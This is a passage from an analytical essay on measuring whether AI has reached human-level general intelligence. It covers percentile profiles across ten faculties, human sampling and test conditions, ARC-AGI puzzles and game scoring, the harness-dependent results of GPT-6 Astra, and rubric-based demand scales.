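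where F is something that helps with all ten faculties and Eₖ is something peculiar to faculty k. F and the ten E terms are independent, and each follows the same standard bell curve. The person is above the median on every faculty if F + Eₖ is positive for every k, which means that F is larger than every one of −E₁, −E₂, …, −E₁₀. That makes eleven independent draws from the same symmetrical curve. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that F is the largest is 1 in 11.

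Other correlations need a numerical calculation:

| Correlation between every pair | People above the median on all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 27 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 4 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 |

The same figures apply when the system is compared with whole people. A system exactly at the median on every faculty does better than a person on all ten only if that person is below the median on all ten. At a correlation of 0.5, that is again 1 person in 11. Another 1 in 11 does better than the system on all ten, and the remaining nine are better on some faculties and worse on others. So a system that has just reached the median on every faculty is still worse than 10 people in 11 on at least one.

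To match half of all people on every faculty at once, the system would have to be at about the 86th percentile on each. The table shows how quickly a uniform profile becomes rare among people as the percentile rises, again with correlations of 0.5.

| System's percentile on every faculty | People at or above that level on all ten | People who beat the system on at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1 in 11 | 10 in 11 |
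| 86th | 1 in 280 | 1 in 2 |
| 99th | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 15 |

The figure of 0.5 is an assumption. The two composite faculties draw on the other eight, which probably raises the correlations. Testers could avoid this assumption by giving all ten sets of tests to the same people. They could then count how many participants the system matches on every faculty and publish that number beside the ten percentiles.

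### A standard that most people would fail

One objection to a definition like this is that it excludes most humans. We call people generally intelligent despite their weaknesses, so it seems strange to refuse the term to a machine with similar ones. A demanding definition can also make AGI look further away than it is, because a critic can always point to the system's worst faculty. Lowering the threshold helps less than one might expect, because with correlations of 0.5 between faculties, it would have to fall to about the 14th percentile on every faculty before half of all people passed.

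One reply is that the threshold for AI need not be one that a typical person meets. People have different weaknesses, so someone who plans badly can work with someone who plans well. Copies of one AI system all have the same weaknesses, so an office staffed only by copies of a system that plans badly would have no one who plans well. If the threshold is meant to show when AI could do without people, it makes sense to require more of one system than of one person. A company could combine several AI systems with different weaknesses, but then the combination should be tested.

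This seems to justify a high mark, but not the description of a system that misses it. Under the first profile's wording, 10 out of 11 people have "significant cognitive weaknesses", because they fall below the median in at least one faculty. A score at the 45th percentile is an ordinary human weakness, while one at the 2nd percentile could stop a system from doing whole categories of work. Burnell and colleagues' recommendation to look at the whole profile is more defensible, because the profile shows how large each shortfall is. People who say that a system "isn't AGI yet" because of one faculty should also say how far below the median the system scores on it.

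### Who belongs in the sample

Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school or the equivalent (a high-school degree in the United States). They want to sample widely to capture the full range of human ability, but they also want to predict how systems will perform in real situations, many of which require knowledge that people gain as adults and through schooling.

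The schooling requirement raises the median. If it excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of adults, the median of the rest would be the 60th percentile of all adults. The real effect would be smaller, because many people who left school early would score well. The proposal also doesn't specify a country or whether the sample should represent the world. Access to schooling differs a lot between countries, so a system could score above the median in one national sample and below it in another.

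A broad sample also sets a low bar for specialised knowledge, which the framework counts under memory. Suppose one adult in 200 is a lawyer and every lawyer knows more law than any non-lawyer. A system at the 99th percentile of the general population would then know less law than every lawyer. Morris and colleagues compared systems with skilled adults in their 2023 levels, which avoids this problem but requires a different group of people for each task. A general sample is better for describing a system's basic faculties, but it doesn't reliably show whether specialists have kept their advantage, particularly because a single memory score would combine law with medicine, history and common sense.

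The sample also has to be large to support claims about its best performers. Burnell and colleagues have good reason not to use the sample's highest score as the standard. That score comes from a single person and tends to rise as more people take the test, so a developer could make the standard easier to beat by recruiting fewer people. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 people will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9.

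The 99th percentile is more stable than the maximum if the sample is big enough. It depends on about ten people in a sample of 1,000, but on only one in a sample of 100, where it is hardly different from the maximum. A system whose true level is the 99th percentile would beat all 100 people in such a sample about 37% of the time.

Even a perfect result leaves many people untested. Suppose a system outperforms everyone in a random sample of 1,000. If 3 people in every 1,000 were actually better than the system, the sample would still miss all of them about once in 20 attempts:

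(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At the usual 95% level of confidence, the result shows only that no more than about 0.3% of the population is better. In a country with 100 million adults, that could still be 300,000 people. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million participants. Recruiting people already known to be excellent would cost far less, but the results would no longer give a percentile of the general population. This seriously limits what profiles can show about "no remaining human advantage". Burnell and colleagues partly acknowledge this by asking for further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from a profile at the 99th percentile.

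### The same test under the same conditions

Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and systems the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools, but the two may still take in a question in different ways. A person has to read it by sight, while a language model receives it directly as text. They regard receiving text directly as an easier version of reading, and think an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

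Their list of matched conditions omits time, motivation and practice, any of which could change a percentile substantially. Time is difficult to match because some systems can try a problem many times in ten minutes and submit the best attempt. A tester could give humans and AI systems equal time, equal money, or no limit on either. Equal time would suit emergency work, where a late answer is useless, while equal money is closer to what an employer cares about.

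Low motivation among participants makes a system look better. Suppose that a fifth of a paid sample clicks through the questions at random, and that the system beats all of these people. If it outperforms a share s of the people who are trying, its measured share is

0.2 + 0.8s

A system at the 37.5th percentile of the people who are trying would therefore score at the median of the whole sample. Bonuses for good answers would help, as would questions that catch people who aren't reading.

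AI systems have a similar problem, because their scores depend on the prompt. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the blogger zxsimon describes building a test for this framework and wondering whether the models were performing as well as they could. zxsimon treats any benchmark score as a model's capability multiplied by how efficiently the prompt draws it out, and would ideally test each model with many prompts and report the range of results. Testers who do this for models should do something comparable for people, perhaps by rewording confusing instructions, so that they don't compare a model's best performance with people's average performance.

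Private questions stop a model from memorising answers, but the model may still have seen thousands of similar puzzles in training. Giving people an hour of practice would make the comparison fairer in this respect, although no realistic amount would match a model's training. How much practice people should get depends on what the result is for. An untrained sample suits a comparison of how people and systems cope with something new. Practised people are needed to support a claim that people have no advantage left, because those who do a job for a living have years of practice at it.

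### Testing a model or a whole system

A modern AI product combines a model with instructions from its developer, tools such as web search, and sometimes the ability to call on other AI systems. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing all of this together, because developers often don't disclose how their products work and the components may be hard to separate. Testing the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the product performs in use. They add that the human brain has specialised parts too, which we don't test separately when judging whether a person is intelligent.

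They accept the drawback that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, the software that manages its prompts, memory and tools. This is like counting a person as more intelligent when they pick up a calculator. A developer could raise a profile by several percentiles without changing the model, so each published profile needs to state which tools and harness the system used.

Tools also change what a test measures. For example, a system with web search can look up answers on a memory test instead of recalling them. Burnell and colleagues recommend considering this separately for each test. Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory. Taking the tools away from both sides would make it measure memory again, but it means testing the system with part of it switched off, which may not be possible.

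People and AI systems with access to the same tools don't necessarily benefit equally from them. A program that runs code is powerful for a language model but almost useless to an adult who has never learned to program. With that tool available, a system could place near the top of a general sample on a test of mathematical reasoning mainly because it can program and most participants can't. That advantage matters to someone deciding whether to use the system, but it makes the result misleading as a measurement of reasoning.

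As with the workarounds that the AGI score excludes, it is probably best to publish results both with and without the tools when the components can be separated. For a claim about human advantage, the fair comparison is between the whole system and a skilled person who has good tools and is trained to use them.

### What the Kaggle competition produced

Burnell and colleagues thought existing benchmarks weren't enough to fill in a profile. They found useful ones for perception, problem solving and world knowledge, but large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the useful benchmarks were also fully public, so models might have trained on them.

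To fill the gaps, Burnell and colleagues ran a $200,000 competition from 17 March to 16 April 2026 on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. It asked the public to design tests of those four faculties and of executive functions, which together make up only half of the ten faculties. The best two entries for each faculty would get $10,000 each, and the best four overall would get $25,000 each.

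GAUGE, a test of metacognition, won one of the four grand prizes. According to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, GAUGE checks how accurately a model judges its own confidence and whether it changes its behaviour when uncertain, for example by declining to answer. A simple question about confidence would not separate these two abilities, since a model can report that it is unsure and then act as if it were certain. The researchers tested eight models on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge.

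Before choosing a different topic for the entry that won, zxsimon considered measuring confidence through bets. Suppose a model gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 3 for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it declines. If it believes that it has a probability p of being right, its expected gain from answering is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is positive only when p is above 0.75, so if a model maximizes its expected score, answering shows that its confidence is above 75%. Changing the penalty would test other levels of confidence. The same bets would work for people, though many people dislike risk, which would make them look less confident than they are.

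zxsimon and a partner won a prize for executive functions with Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games. In one group of games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so the player may have to abandon a plan. In one run, Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five days of game time on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake but kept building. The other games are battles in which the player has to discover which creatures are strong against which. The open model Qwen3-30B found a good match on its third turn, spent many more turns confirming that the alternatives were worse, and committed to its choice around the time the rules reversed.

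Failures like these help show how models plan, but Turn Bench's results can't yet be used to place a model at a human percentile. All five of its human testers found the games trivial. With five people, a percentile can only move in steps of 20, and if all five win every game, their scores have no spread to compare a model against. Five successes are also weak evidence about adults in general. If only 55% of adults could win, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that five randomly chosen adults would all win.

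Matching the conditions would also take more work. To save computing costs, the software ends a farm game and awards a win as soon as a model switches to the right plan, because models that do so nearly always go on to win. People would need the same rule, or an arithmetic mistake near the end could make them lose a game that a model would already have won. A full run of 800 games would take a person 67 hours at five minutes per game, so human participants would have to play a small selection. Anyone can also play the games online, which makes it easier for developers to train models on them, although new scenarios would reduce that problem.

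The Eros Innovation announcement doesn't mention any human participants. Someone would have to give GAUGE to a suitable human sample before it could become part of a profile. An opinion piece, nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, relays a complaint that another grand-prize entry was obviously AI-generated. It doesn't identify the entry and cites only comments on the forum Hacker News, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the winning tests.

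Even a large human sample would not show whether success at these tests predicts success at work. zxsimon points out that psychologists have spent decades linking people's test scores to professional performance, while little comparable evidence exists for language models, and concedes that Turn Bench doesn't supply any. Burnell and colleagues treat their profiles as a way to explain a system's failures, and insist that anyone who plans to deploy a system should also test it on the actual work.

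## ARC-AGI: looking for tasks that people find easy and AI finds hard

François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, checks for a remaining human advantage by looking for tasks that ordinary people can do and AI can't. This is more direct than placing a system at a percentile on every faculty. He argues that AGI hasn't arrived as long as someone can still build such tasks. ARC Prize said the same of the gap between people and AI when it previewed its third test: "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI."

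This approach avoids most of the choices that make other definitions hard to apply, since one kind of task is enough to show that a gap exists, without weights or a full list of human abilities. But meeting the criterion would not show that people have no advantage left, because it concerns tasks that ordinary people find easy. An AI system could meet it while the best surgeons and mathematicians still did better work.

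### Intelligence as efficient learning

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, rather than skill at any particular task. Suppose two players reach the same standard at a card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but the first learned far more from each hand. A developer can often make a system skilled at a familiar task by giving it enough training data, so a high score on such a task is weak evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense.

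The foundation's paper on its latest test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), applies this idea to AGI, defining it as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The foundation's tests cover only a small part of "any skill". They use abstract puzzles that depend on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist when they move, simple geometry, and the fact that some things pursue goals. The puzzles contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". This is meant to give people and AI systems roughly the same useful background knowledge, so that a difference in their results reflects how well they learn.

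### The first two tests

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grid of each pair contains several grey shapes, and the second is identical except that the largest shape is red. The test-taker should therefore colour the largest shape in the new grid red. People take about 30 seconds on an average puzzle. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

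The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. For several years, training language models on more text did little to raise their scores. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% by adjusting a model to each puzzle's examples before it answered. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they reply, also did much better than earlier language models. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%, according to ARC Prize's page on the model.

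ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) kept the format, but its puzzles use rules with several steps and take people about five minutes on average. For each puzzle, at least two people had found the solution within two attempts, although the average person tested scored 60%. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the 2025 competition, gives 24% as the top score.

ARC Prize believes that both tests have lost some of their value because companies have trained their models, intentionally or not, on similar puzzles. A model can invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. ARC Prize's evidence is a transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to ARC-AGI's colours without being told which number stood for which. This is good evidence that the model's training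 included ARC-AGI data, but it doesn't show how much of its score depended on that.

A gap between people and AI on a test can therefore close because the AI has become better at learning new things, or because its training covered so many similar tasks that little was left to learn.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaced static puzzles with 135 small games. Each game uses a 64 × 64 grid with up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the goal or the rules. The game tu93, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and a new player has to work out what they control, how the guards behave and what ends the level. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

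The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To make lucky wins rare, the designers accepted a level only if random moves would solve it at most once in 10,000 tries. They also checked that the games differed enough from each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

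The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. It uses 55 of the private games to test companies' models and the other 55 for an open competition. The private games are harder, and the designers made them different from the public ones so that training on the public games would help less.

Nearly 500 members of the public tried candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. They got $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished, and could try each game only once. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. It tested 414 games to get the benchmark's 135.

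This is what ARC Prize means when it says that people can solve 100% of the games. A typical person can't necessarily solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

A panel of ten can also let through games that very few people could finish. If only one person in ten can finish a game, the chance that at least two people in a random panel of ten will do so is

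1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.26

So about a quarter of such games would pass. They would still show a human advantage if AI failed them, but calling them easy for ordinary people would be an exaggeration.

### How the score works, and which human run sets 100%

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a system needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. Write hₗ for the human baseline on level l, counted in actions, and aₗ for the number of actions the system used. Its score for a level that it finishes is

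Sₗ = min(1.15, (hₗ / aₗ)²)

and its score for an unfinished level is 0. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The square is there to penalise systems that try everything until something works. (The formula printed in the paper squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, but the text gives the maximum as 115%.)

Later levels count for more, with level l getting weight l. If a game has n levels and the system finishes the first k, its score for the game is the smaller of these two numbers:

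(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

(1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The first number stops a system from making up for unfinished levels by playing the others very efficiently. The overall score is the average across all the games.

Suppose a game has five levels. A system matches the human baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and fails level 5. Its score is

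(1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15 ≈ 32%

although it finished four levels out of five. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a system can compute for as long as it likes between moves without losing points.

The human baseline changed soon after the launch. At first, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, it came from the second-best of ten players, and scores on each level were capped at 100%. In April the foundation switched to the median player on each level and raised the cap to 115%. It had found at least one level where an unlucky early choice could make the best possible result unreachable, so a baseline close to the best run partly rewarded luck.

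The paper calls the new baseline the "upper-median best" run, a phrase that the forum user momom2 reasonably says doesn't make sense. The paper's example is clearer. If four or five people finish a level, the baseline is the third-lowest number of actions among them. People who don't finish aren't included. On the last level of bp35, the baseline is therefore based on the two people who got that far.

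A score of 100% thus represents a player who finishes every level of every game, each about as efficiently as the median person who finished it. Most people would score much lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used the foundation's records of human games to estimate that the average tester scored 48%.

That figure is compatible with people solving every game, because many players don't finish and the later levels they miss have the most weight. Someone who clears the first five levels of a nine-level game at exactly the baseline gets 15/45, or 33%. Slow play also lowers the score more than fast play raises it. If the baseline is 20 actions, a player who takes 30 gets 44% for the level and a player who takes 15 gets 115%, so they average only about 80%.

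OpenAI stood to benefit from a low human score, since its models were doing badly at the time. But the records for the public games are open, so anyone can check the estimate. The average human score on the unpublished games is probably even lower, because those games are harder.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% in under six months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% under the original scoring, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% in the April version of the paper. In Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI.

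Scores rose quickly. By late July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, and ARC Prize's page on Claude Opus 5 reported a score of 30.16%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported best scores for the new model of 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with what it calls a Provider Adapter. Both scores came from the 55 games that the foundation uses to test companies' models.

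The two harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. Models such as Astra write private reasoning before they reply. The Standard harness discards this reasoning after every move, so the model keeps only the notes in its visible reply. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning between moves, although nobody outside OpenAI can read it. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter also replaces older material with a condensed version, a process called compaction.

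OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning and deleted the oldest material once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model also lost its record of earlier moves. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 40 grids at a time. When OpenAI kept the private reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Its score was still below the 48% OpenAI estimated for the average person.

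For Astra, the harness mattered more than how hard the model was set to think:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which it keeps.

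### Which score answers which question

The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with models from other companies, because all the models play under the same minimal conditions. After Astra's launch, many people compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that these scores came from different harnesses and that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

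The 99.9% shows what Astra can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. It also seems the better figure for a comparison with people. The players at the testing centre could remember their plans from one move to the next, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning after each move gives it a handicap they didn't have. Keeping that reasoning is a general feature of OpenAI's products and gives the model no advice about the games.

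ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness, however, because it gives a model all the information it needs to solve each game, and the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with that. A model that leaves something important out of its notes does have a weakness, which could matter in long projects where one worker has to hand over to another. But the weakness is specific to keeping notes, and a score of 62.7% is little evidence of whether people learn the games more efficiently. Even this score is above OpenAI's estimate for the average person on easier games.

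With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to stay more efficient, because it thought AI would need much more exploration even when it won. Instead, leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. Astra seems to have understood quite a lot, since it recorded objects, rules and plans in its notes, using a compact notation of its own such as "extend8 to3" for lengthening one part of a mechanism.

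People were still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 per game, while the foundation paid human players about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it counts only actions. Its designers chose actions as a single measure of efficiency to stand in for time, data, computing and risk, but an AI system can take fewer actions by doing a lot of computing between them.

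The number of actions also doesn't measure how much relevant experience a system had before it started. Chollet's definition is supposed to account for this experience, so the test uses new, unpublished games, but the foundation can't inspect everything that a company trained its model on. If OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, its score would be weaker evidence that it can learn quickly in an unfamiliar field.

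People and models also receive the games in different forms. People see a picture, while the models in these tests receive a grid as text. The paper argues that perception isn't what limits models, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game when it used a harness built by researchers at Duke University, and 0% without the harness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that performance depends on perception rather than planning. The Duke result doesn't rule this out, because the harness let the model run Python code to extract information from earlier grids, which may have helped it perceive them. If perception was a large part of the problem, the low scores in March exaggerated how much worse AI was at learning.

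### Why ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI

OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the test can measure almost no further improvement. ARC Prize agrees that Astra's efficiency surpasses the human baseline and calls the result a major milestone. Some people claimed in September that Astra is AGI, but ARC Prize says it isn't making that claim.

The foundation's main reason is that the games are much simpler than the real world. Their format is tightly limited, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite way to win. A person starting a new job has to deal with colleagues who change their minds, goals that aren't fully worked out and mistakes that are discovered weeks later. ARC Prize adds that it has said since the launch that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

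That is a sound position, but Astra's result weakens one of the foundation's arguments. In the spring, the paper said that even the latest models had a limited ability to handle new domains, and called this a key reason they fell short of AGI. Astra then learned dozens of unpublished games more efficiently than the human baseline. Making that argument now requires evidence from other new domains, or evidence that Astra had trained on very similar games.

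ARC Prize's comparison also doesn't show that no person does better at the games themselves. Its baseline is the median of the people who finished a level, and Astra failed to beat even that on 4% of levels in its run at maximum effort. The stronger claim would require comparing Astra with the fewest actions that any first-time player needed on each level, which the foundation has recorded.

On 18 November 2026, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first to reach 100%. The size of the improvement depends on the harness, since 100% would be only 0.1 points above GPT-6 Astra's score with the Provider Adapter but 37 points above its score with the Standard harness.

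A separate open competition uses the other 55 games, and entrants must publish their code to receive a prize. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent that scores 100%. The leading entry at the end of June, from Tufa Labs, used a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python programs. The foundation scheduled the results for 4 December 2026.

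### One counterexample, or a thousand successes

One task that people do better than AI is enough to refute the claim that people have no advantage left, so a low score on ARC-AGI-3 could refute it in March. A nearly perfect score in September couldn't prove the claim, because to do that the games would have to represent everything that people can do.

Even a refutation depends on the test conditions. In the game that Opus 4.6 failed without a harness but nearly mastered with one, people appear to have an advantage only when the model has no harness. Opus 4.6 also scored 0% on bp35, with or without the Duke harness, so that gap didn't come only from the lack of a harness. But only two of 14 people finished bp35, so it is better evidence that some people had an advantage than that people in general did.

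Random sampling can give a more limited kind of positive evidence. The calculation that limited how many people could still be better than a system that beat everyone in a random sample also works for tasks. If testers draw n tasks at random from a large pool and find no human advantage on any of them, the largest share of the pool on which people could still have an advantage, at 95% confidence, is

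1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 tasks, that is just under 1%. In a pool of 100,000, it would still allow for nearly 1,000 tasks.

This calculation assumes that testers notice the human advantage in every sampled task that has one. If they tested only a few people on each task and noticed half of the advantages, the limit would double to about 2%. The limit also applies only to the pool the tasks came from. A random sample of grid games can't put any limit on how often people do better at nursing or negotiation, and nobody has a list of all human tasks to sample from.

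The formula doesn't apply to Astra's results, where it would give a limit of about 5%, because the foundation didn't draw the 55 games at random from a larger pool. Its designers invented the games, kept the ones that people could finish, and sorted them into deliberately different sets. They were looking for games that AI would fail, following a rule that *ARC Prize 2025* describes as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

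A deliberate search is much better than random sampling at finding rare failures. Suppose people have an advantage on 50 tasks in a pool of 100,000. A random sample of 300 tasks has about a 14% chance of including one of them. If a researcher knows where AI systems tend to struggle, and people do better on 5% of the tasks she picks, she has about a 95% chance of finding one within 60 tasks.

The disadvantage is that her results don't show how common such tasks are. An AI system could fail every task in a test built this way and still do better than people at nearly everything else. The score of 0.5% in March therefore showed that the designers had found a kind of task on which leading models did extremely badly, not that AI had reached 0.5% of human ability.

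A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the searchers may have lacked time or imagination. It is stronger evidence if they are skilled, have found failures in earlier systems, and try many different kinds of task. They should publish how many candidate tasks they tried and how long they spent, since a failed search of a few hours is very weak evidence. Deliberate search works well alongside random sampling, because sampling can put an upper limit on how common human advantages are likely to be in a known pool of tasks, and deliberate search can find rare advantages and ones outside that pool.

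### Does the test always move on?

An obvious objection is that Chollet and his colleagues keep changing the standard for AGI. When AI did well on ARC-AGI-1, they introduced ARC-AGI-2, then ARC-AGI-3, and they are now considering another test. If a new test follows every success, it is unclear what result could persuade them that AGI had arrived.

The designers reply that new tests are part of the method. The paper calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target" and says that new versions are therefore necessary as AI improves. If AGI means that people can no longer find tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI, the only way to check is to keep looking, because success on an old test shows only that one gap has closed. The search could end if the designers tried to make another test and failed.

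I think this reply answers the charge that the method is unfair, but the method still has no stopping rule. Someone has to decide how many failed attempts are enough, who should make them and what kinds of task they should try. Otherwise a critic can always say that nobody has thought of the right task yet. The foundation could announce the size of a search before it starts, for example 20 independent teams with six months each, and say what it would conclude if none of them succeeded. That wouldn't prove that no gap exists, but it would allow for a result in favour of AGI as well as against it.

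The ARC-AGI tests are becoming outdated faster. ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult for AI for about five years, while AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months. This could mean that the remaining gaps between people and AI are narrower, or that companies now put more effort into closing any gap that a well-known test reveals. In either case, a new test of this kind may be out of date soon after its designers finish checking it on people.

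For its next test, ARC Prize says it is exploring how to evaluate "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation", where recursive self-improvement means AI improving itself or its successors. Ordinary people don't find it easy to improve an AI system or make an original discovery. If AI failed such a test, it would show that some experts still had an advantage, or perhaps only that the task was hard for everyone. It would show the gap that Chollet's criterion describes only if the designers could again find members of the public who passed.

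## General demand scales and whether one test can measure people and AI alike

A score of 80% on a memory test can't be compared directly with 80% on a geometry test, because each percentage depends on how hard the questions were. Even on tests of the same ability, scores can vary widely. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a company summary of research on this problem, reports that one model can score above 90% on easier reasoning tests and below 15% on harder ones. The percentiles in Google DeepMind's profiles avoid this problem, but they require testing a human sample on every set of tasks. An ARC-AGI score applies only to ARC-AGI's own puzzles.

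*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each question by how much of each ability it demands, and describes a model by the level of demand at which it starts to fail. If the same scales worked for people, they would give a capability profile the common unit it lacks.

### Difficulty and ability on one scale

Psychologists already put questions and test-takers on one scale with item response theory. In a common version, the chance that a test-taker with ability θ answers an item correctly is

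P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply success rises with ability. When θ = b, the chance is 50%, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of solving it. Take an item with b = 1 and a = 1.5, on a scale where 0 is the average ability of the group and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Ability θ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
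|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving the item | 5% | 18% | 50% | 82% | 95% |

Because the analyst estimates abilities and difficulties together, two people can answer different questions and still get comparable scores.

The scale has no natural zero, however. If every ability θ and difficulty b rose by 5, θ − b would stay the same, and so would every prediction. Analysts usually set the zero at the average ability of the test-takers, which works well for people because human populations change slowly. The ADeLe Team, which developed the demand scales, objects that the population of AI models changes every few months and the scale moves with it. Its example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many models' benchmark results. An analyst could keep the scale fixed by fixing the scores of a few old models, but the item difficulties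 would still depend on which models took the test.

### Rating what an item demands

Zhou and colleagues fix an item's difficulty before any model attempts it. They wrote 18 rubrics, each rating one demand from 0 (the item doesn't make that demand at all) to 5 or more, with three example items for each level.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; spotting relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
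| Knowledge (5) | Applied, formal, natural and social sciences; everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | How unusual the task is; how long a competent person would need |

Another number measures how hard the item's answer is to guess. The two "other" scales matter because test designers often make a benchmark harder without demanding more of any ability. For example, if a grader marks ten easy sums as one question, that question is harder to get right than a single sum, but it doesn't require better arithmetic.

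Zhou and colleagues tied the levels to how few people can solve an item, so that level 3 on one scale is comparable with level 3 on another. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l − 1) can solve an item at level l, which means one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. A level-4 memory question and a level-4 geometry question should therefore be solvable by about the same share of people.

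That is a real improvement on comparing percentages, but tasks that equally few people can do aren't necessarily equally hard. Few people know the bus timetable of a small Estonian town, for example, because few have any reason to learn it. The shares are also assumptions. Zhou and colleagues based those for the knowledge scales on statistics about how many people reach each stage of education, then extended the pattern to the other scales.

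An example from Zhou and colleagues suggests how far off a level could be. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. They write that this may be level 4 for modelling other minds. By their rule, only one person in 1,000 could solve it, yet most children can by the time they start school. This may just be a careless example, but until someone gives the items to a large human sample, an item's level is only a judgement about how many people could solve it.

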